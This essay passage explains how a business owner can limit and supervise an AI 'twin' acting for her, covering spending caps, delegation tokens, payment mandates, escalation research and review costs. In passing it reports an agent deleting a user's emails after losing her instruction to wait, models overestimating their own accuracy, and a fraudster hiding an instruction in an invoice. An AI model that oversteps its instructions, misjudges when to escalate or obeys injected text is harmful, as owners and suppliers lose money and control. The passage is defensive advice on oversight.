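The head baker might have a twin too, and he and the owner could disagree about who keeps it when he leaves. Richard Skellett of Bloor thinks a twin should belong to the individual. Josh Bersin suggests that work and inventions created on the job belong to the employer, though he says he is not an intellectual-property lawyer. Bersin also sees keeping departing employees' knowledge as one of the big uses of a twin.

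Bersin is probably right about much of the source material. In the US and the UK, the employer usually owns the copyright in documents that employees write as part of their jobs. But a twin contains more than documents. English law lets departing employees take their general skill and knowledge with them, though not the employer's trade secrets. The head baker can take his way of judging dough by feel, even if the bakery owns the copyright in every email in which he described it.

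Other rules cover his voice and face. Many US states give people some control over the commercial use of their likeness. Since 2025, California has also restricted contracts for digital replicas. A term that lets a realistic replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Legislators wrote the law with performers in mind, but its wording covers "personal or professional services". In the EU, data-protection law also gives employees rights over their personal data, whoever owns the copyright.

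A fair arrangement would therefore divide the twin. The bakery could keep the recipes and order records, while the head baker took back his voice, name and any private messages. Skellett's view is more persuasive for a twin that keeps speaking as the person, and Bersin's for a searchable archive of their work. The bakery also has its own reason to stop using the baker's name. If the twin keeps answering suppliers as him after he has left, they may reasonably think he still works there, and the bakery will have to deal with whatever the twin promises them.

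The owner has a similar problem if the bakery is a company and she sells it. The buyer would normally get the company's records, which may include the archive behind her twin. Unless the sale contract covers the twin, the new owners could use it to negotiate with her old suppliers in her voice.

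## How can an absent owner limit and supervise a twin?

The bakery owner wants a twin because she will be unavailable, but somebody has to be available to supervise it. She can reduce the supervision it needs by making most of the choices before she leaves. A bank can enforce a spending limit while she is on a plane, and the head baker can switch the twin off without knowing how it works. A person then has fewer decisions to review during the two weeks.

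### Sorting the decisions

She should start by listing the decisions. Two weeks of email and bank records from the same season last year would show most of them. Suppose she counts 420, or 30 a day. They will probably fall into about a dozen types, and she can give each type one of three settings.

| Setting | What the twin may do | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Write something for a person to edit and send | Replies to complaints, answers to a café that wants credit |
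| Act with approval | Carry out a step after a named person agrees | Unusually large flour orders, changes to the rota |
| Act alone | Carry out a step and record it | Repeat flour orders, questions about delivery times |

Some decisions, such as hiring or taking on a new supplier, can wait until the owner gets back. The twin should need approval for anything she hasn't listed, because otherwise it could do whatever she forgot to mention.

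Mark Thomas of Escoute Consulting took five weeks to build the guardrails for his own twin, according to IT Brew. They set what the twin can access, which decisions it can make, and when it must escalate a decision to a human. At the bakery, the twin might have access to the ordering system but not the payroll, and it might reorder flour on its own but escalate any order above $500. Thomas runs a technology-governance firm, so he had more practice at this than most owners. The bakery's decisions are probably simpler, but his experience suggests that the night before a trip is too late to start setting up a twin.

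### Limits outside the model

Summer Yue's agent had probably lost her instruction to wait by the time it started deleting her emails, so the bakery owner shouldn't rely on an instruction to protect her money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain-language instructions are useful for describing a task but too ambiguous to enforce a limit alone. It recommends setting firm limits on resources such as accounts, files and websites, because ordinary software can check these without interpreting a sentence. Someone who tricks the model still can't make it use an account it has no access to.

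South and colleagues propose letting the owner write these rules in ordinary language. She would write "the twin may pay our two flour mills", and a language model would turn that into a formal rule listing the mills' accounts. She would check the rule before it took effect, in case it included a mill she no longer uses. South and colleagues admit that people may miss such errors, especially in long rules.

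The simplest cap is a separate bank account that holds $3,000 and has no overdraft, so the twin can't spend more than that from the account, whatever mistakes it makes. If her bank allows it, she can also limit payments to $500 each and to known suppliers.

A limit on each payment isn't enough, because the twin could still place three orders of $400. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking what human delegates and AI agents may do, therefore limits the total as well. Its software sets the money aside before approving a payment, so that two payments made at the same moment can't both use the last $500. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of the session so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. The bakery's software might let the twin update a supplier's bank details or pay that supplier, but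 never do one straight after the other.

Promises are harder to cap than payments, because no bank can block the twin from agreeing to supply a café with 400 rolls. The owner can have her email software hold any message to a new address, and she can make customers order through a form that accepts only quantities the bakery can bake. She can also tell the cafés and mills what the twin may agree to, which would also help her legally.

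Questions about allergens need even more care. If the twin wrongly tells a café that a loaf contains no nuts, a spending cap won't protect the person who eats it. The twin should send the bakery's standard allergen sheet or pass the question to the head baker.

### Proof of whom the twin acts for

A mill that receives an order from the twin needs to know that the order comes from the bakery and that the owner has permitted it. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets someone, for example, give a calendar app access to their airline bookings. OAuth suits an absent owner because its designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline.

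The proposal uses three digital credentials, or tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the owner.
- The agent ID token identifies the twin's software and can list its known limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two. The owner signs it, and it can state what the twin may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether she has withdrawn it.

The mill's software would check these tokens before accepting an order. A fraudster with a copy of the owner's voice would fail the check. The mill would also see the twin's $500 limit, so it could hardly claim later to have thought the twin was allowed to agree to $10,000. South and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for courts to rely on apparent authority.

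The owner might have to authorise the twin separately at each service, and the company that vouches for her identity, such as Google, could track where the twin does business. The system also works only if the other business uses it, and a small mill that takes orders by email probably can't read a token. For now, the owner would do better to ring the miller before she leaves and agree on a limit for the twin's orders and a phone number to call about anything above it.

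### Payment mandates

Payment companies have started to use similar proof for purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a buyer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* includes a "Human Not Present" mode for buyers who won't see the final order. At the bakery, it would work like this:

1. The owner signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions, such as the supplier and the maximum price. She does this on a screen that no language model controls.
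2. The twin puts together an order, and the mill signs it to fix its contents.
3. The twin signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order and sends it with the owner's open one.
4. The mill and the payment companies use ordinary software to check that the order meets her conditions.
5. They return receipts, which she or the mill can use as evidence in a dispute.

The specification recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the AI agent finish its task, and it forbids the agent from using one mandate to approve several orders. Before a two-week trip, the owner would therefore need to sign a batch of mandates for flour orders, or else sign new ones from her phone.

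Mastercard and Google have introduced a compatible system called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of the buyer's identity, the instructions to the AI agent and the resulting transaction. An agent has used it to buy a cup of coffee, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is closer to what the bakery needs because it lets a business list permitted purchases and set spending limits, which the system enforces at the point of payment. In a Singapore pilot, an AI agent used it to buy digital services.

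Few people use such systems yet. Mastercard's chief executive said on an earnings call in autumn 2026 that this market was in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, cites a survey of British and American fashion shoppers in which only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. But people may enjoy choosing clothes more than business owners enjoy ordering supplies, so that figure is a poor guide to what businesses will do.

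A mandate can prove that the owner permitted a purchase, but not that it was wise. A bakery owner might sign a mandate for up to $500 of flour from her usual mill, and the twin might spend it all on rye flour that she doesn't need. Every signature would be valid, and the record might make the payment harder to dispute because it shows that she authorised it. Mastercard told Sataua that Verifiable Intent could help resolve disputes, but did not specify who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions.

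### Someone to ask

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that write software, advises naming the person responsible for each escalated decision. At the bakery, the head baker is the natural choice for stock and rotas. He has never dealt with the bank, so the owner might name her husband or a bookkeeper for payments and give that person signing rights. Whoever she chooses should make a few payments while she is still there to help.

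A request for a decision also has to contain enough information to make one. For example, the twin could tell a head baker that the mill has raised its flour price by 20%, that the bakery has enough flour until Thursday, and that the twin is holding the order until he chooses between paying the higher price and trying the second mill. The message "Problem with flour order" would not give him enough information to choose.

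The owner should also decide what the twin does if nobody replies. In most cases it should wait, but for flour she could let it repeat last week's order if stock falls below two days' supply and the order is within the cap.

Products are beginning to support this kind of arrangement. Xu and colleagues mention Claude Duet, an experimental release from October 2026 that continues delegated tasks while the user is away and notifies them when it needs a decision.

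A twin may not recognise when it should escalate a decision to its owner. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when its prediction had about a 53% chance of being right; the figure for GPT-5-nano was about 91%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition.

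When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice about whether to escalate 87% of the time, up from 65%. Fine-tuning another model made its choices almost perfect, but only when the researchers also told it how reliable each prediction was, which is information the bakery's twin would rarely have.

Eric Yuan's plan to handle only the emails that his twin flags as difficult is therefore risky. An owner should decide which cases a person reviews mainly by using facts that ordinary software can check, such as the amount of a payment or whether the customer is new. Cases where the twin reports low confidence can be added, but high confidence shouldn't exempt a case that those checks select.

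Too many approval requests can be as bad as too few. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them properly. The owner should therefore estimate in advance how many requests she will get. If a tenth of her 420 decisions need approval, the twin will send 42 requests, or three a day. For the most serious requests, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests having the reviewer answer independently before seeing the AI's recommendation.

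### Logs, rehearsals and an off switch

The head baker and the person in charge of payments should both be able to read a log of what the twin has done. The email provider and the bank should supply the entries, because a model's own account of its actions is weak evidence. The owner can add a checklist of expected tasks, such as the Tuesday flour order, so that someone notices if the twin misses one.

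Before she leaves, the owner should test the twin on her past decisions of each type and move any type it handles badly to the draft setting. She could then spend a few days at home acting as though she were abroad, with the twin connected to her real mailbox and working under its real limits. This would test the head baker as well as the twin. If he rings her six times on the first day, her instructions aren't ready.

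The twin's access should expire on the day the owner is due back, unless she renews it. If she falls ill or dies, the twin will stop ordering flour even if nobody remembers to turn it off.

The head baker also needs a way to stop the twin sooner. He should be able to cut off its access to the email account and the bank, since a message telling it to stop might not work. He also has to cancel every permission that gives it access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. If both the owner and the head baker have connected the twin to the ordering system, cancelling only her permission might leave it with access through his.

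### Should a twin commit its owner at all?

Andersson and Elmqvist would reject part of this arrangement, because they think a twin should never impersonate the person or take actions on their behalf. The twin they propose would pass on what the owner knows and thinks, and give colleagues an easy way to send her their doubts. At the bakery, it could still answer the driver's question about a back door, but a person would have to place the flour order.

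A more permissive position is that a twin may act while its owner is away if she can inspect and correct what it did. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views, and can then join debates without asking. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has contributed, and the website immediately recalculates the group's conclusion. The user also gets a weekly email about an action that may have misrepresented them.

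Hardly anyone used these controls. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, which is some reason to doubt that revisions were rare because the agents had represented their users well. Corrections usually updated the agent's memory but didn't change what it had already said in similar debates.

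An owner's money is at stake, so she has more reason to check her twin than someone whose agent has given a dull opinion online. But she is on holiday, and being able to correct the twin helps only if she does it in time. If she is late, the bakery may be unable to recover a payment, whereas the website can recalculate a group's conclusion whenever a user changes an opinion.

The permissive position therefore works for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a rota the head baker can change the next morning. Andersson and Elmqvist's rule is better for new contracts, credit and anything personal. The two sides may not disagree much about routine flour orders, because an ordinary AI agent can place them in the bakery's name without imitating the owner.

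### Which decisions are worth reviewing?

Reviewing a decision is worth the cost if

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of review.

A review is worthwhile when the expected loss from a mistake is more than the cost of the review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost–loss model. If the twin makes a mistake in 2% of decisions and a review costs $10 of somebody's time, the owner should have someone review any decision where a mistake would cost more than $500, since 0.02 × $500 = $10.

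This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the reviewer's errors to the calculation. If the head baker misses half of the twin's mistakes, his review reduces the chance of error from 2% to 1%, and is worth paying $10 for only when the possible loss is above $1,000. If he misses all of them, his review is never worth paying for. The owner should therefore choose a reviewer who understands the decision, even if someone else is easier to reach.

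Suppose that 42 of the 420 decisions are above the $500 threshold and that the reviewer catches every mistake in them. The other 378 go ahead without review, and a mistake in one of those costs $100 on average. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The expected costs, meaning the averages over many such absences, are:

| Cost | Calculation | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 42 × $10 | $420 |
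| Ordinary mistakes | 378 × 0.02 × $100 | $756 |
| Rare disasters without a cap | 378 × 0.001 × $50,000 | $18,900 |
| Rare disasters with a $500 cap | 378 × 0.001 × $500 | $189 |

The first two rows come to $1,176, which many owners would pay for two weeks away. The third row adds $18,900 to the expected cost, based on a 1-in-1,000 chance that each unreviewed decision causes a $50,000 loss. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice that looks routine.

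Eliminating all of the twin's ordinary mistakes would save the owner only $756, while limiting every rare loss to $500 would save her $18,711. Hard caps on rare losses can therefore matter far more than average accuracy, although a bank can cap only losses from payments that pass through it.

Reviewing every decision would take too long to replace a cap. With the rare disasters included, each unreviewed decision has an expected cost of $52 (0.02 × $100 + 0.001 × $50,000), so by the formula all 420 are worth reviewing. But if $10 pays for 20 minutes of the head baker's time, reviewing them all would take him 140 hours, or ten hours a day for two weeks. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that a reviewer's time costs more when other tasks are waiting, and the head baker also has to run the ovens. Reviewing 42 decisions would take him an hour a day over the same two weeks.

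The owner would learn little about the rare losses from her own experience. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster among a trip's 378 decisions is 1 − 0.999³⁷⁸, or about 31%. She would have about a 47% chance (0.69²) of two trips without a disaster, and might then raise the cap before the third.

### A human deputy, or a closed shop

The owner could instead hire a temporary manager. Suppose one costs $3,000 for two weeks and makes mistakes about as expensive as the capped twin's. After subtracting $420 for reviews, the twin would save her $2,580 a trip before software fees. Xu and colleagues argue that the cost of delegating should also include the time people spend specifying, supervising and correcting the work. If setting up the twin took five weeks of her time, as Thomas's guardrails did, and she values a week at $2,000, the savings would not cover the $10,000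 setup cost until the fourth trip.

Unlike the twin, a human deputy can also visit the mill or calm an angry café manager in person, and he owes the owner a legal duty to follow her instructions. The twin is available at any hour and can search years of her email in seconds. But people still have to approve payments and deal with emergencies, so the twin can reduce a deputy's work but can't replace him.

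This suggests combining a temporary manager with a twin. A manager who doesn't know the bakery could ask the twin how the owner usually handles a late delivery, then make the decision himself. That would make the job easier to learn in a few days, and it would satisfy Andersson and Elmqvist because the twin wouldn't commit anyone to anything.

Closing for two weeks prevents any mistakes by the twin and makes the cost easier to predict. If the bakery normally has $8,000 left over two weeks after paying for ingredients, and its rent and wages stay the same, closing costs $8,000. Some cafés might also stay with whichever bakery supplies them in the meantime. Closing would be much cheaper in a month when the cafés shut too, or if the staff took their paid holidays then.

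The owner could also keep the bakery open but fill only its standing orders. Everyone else would get an automatic reply saying that she will consider new customers, credit and special requests when she gets back. She would lose some sales, but the twin would have far fewer than 420 decisions to make.
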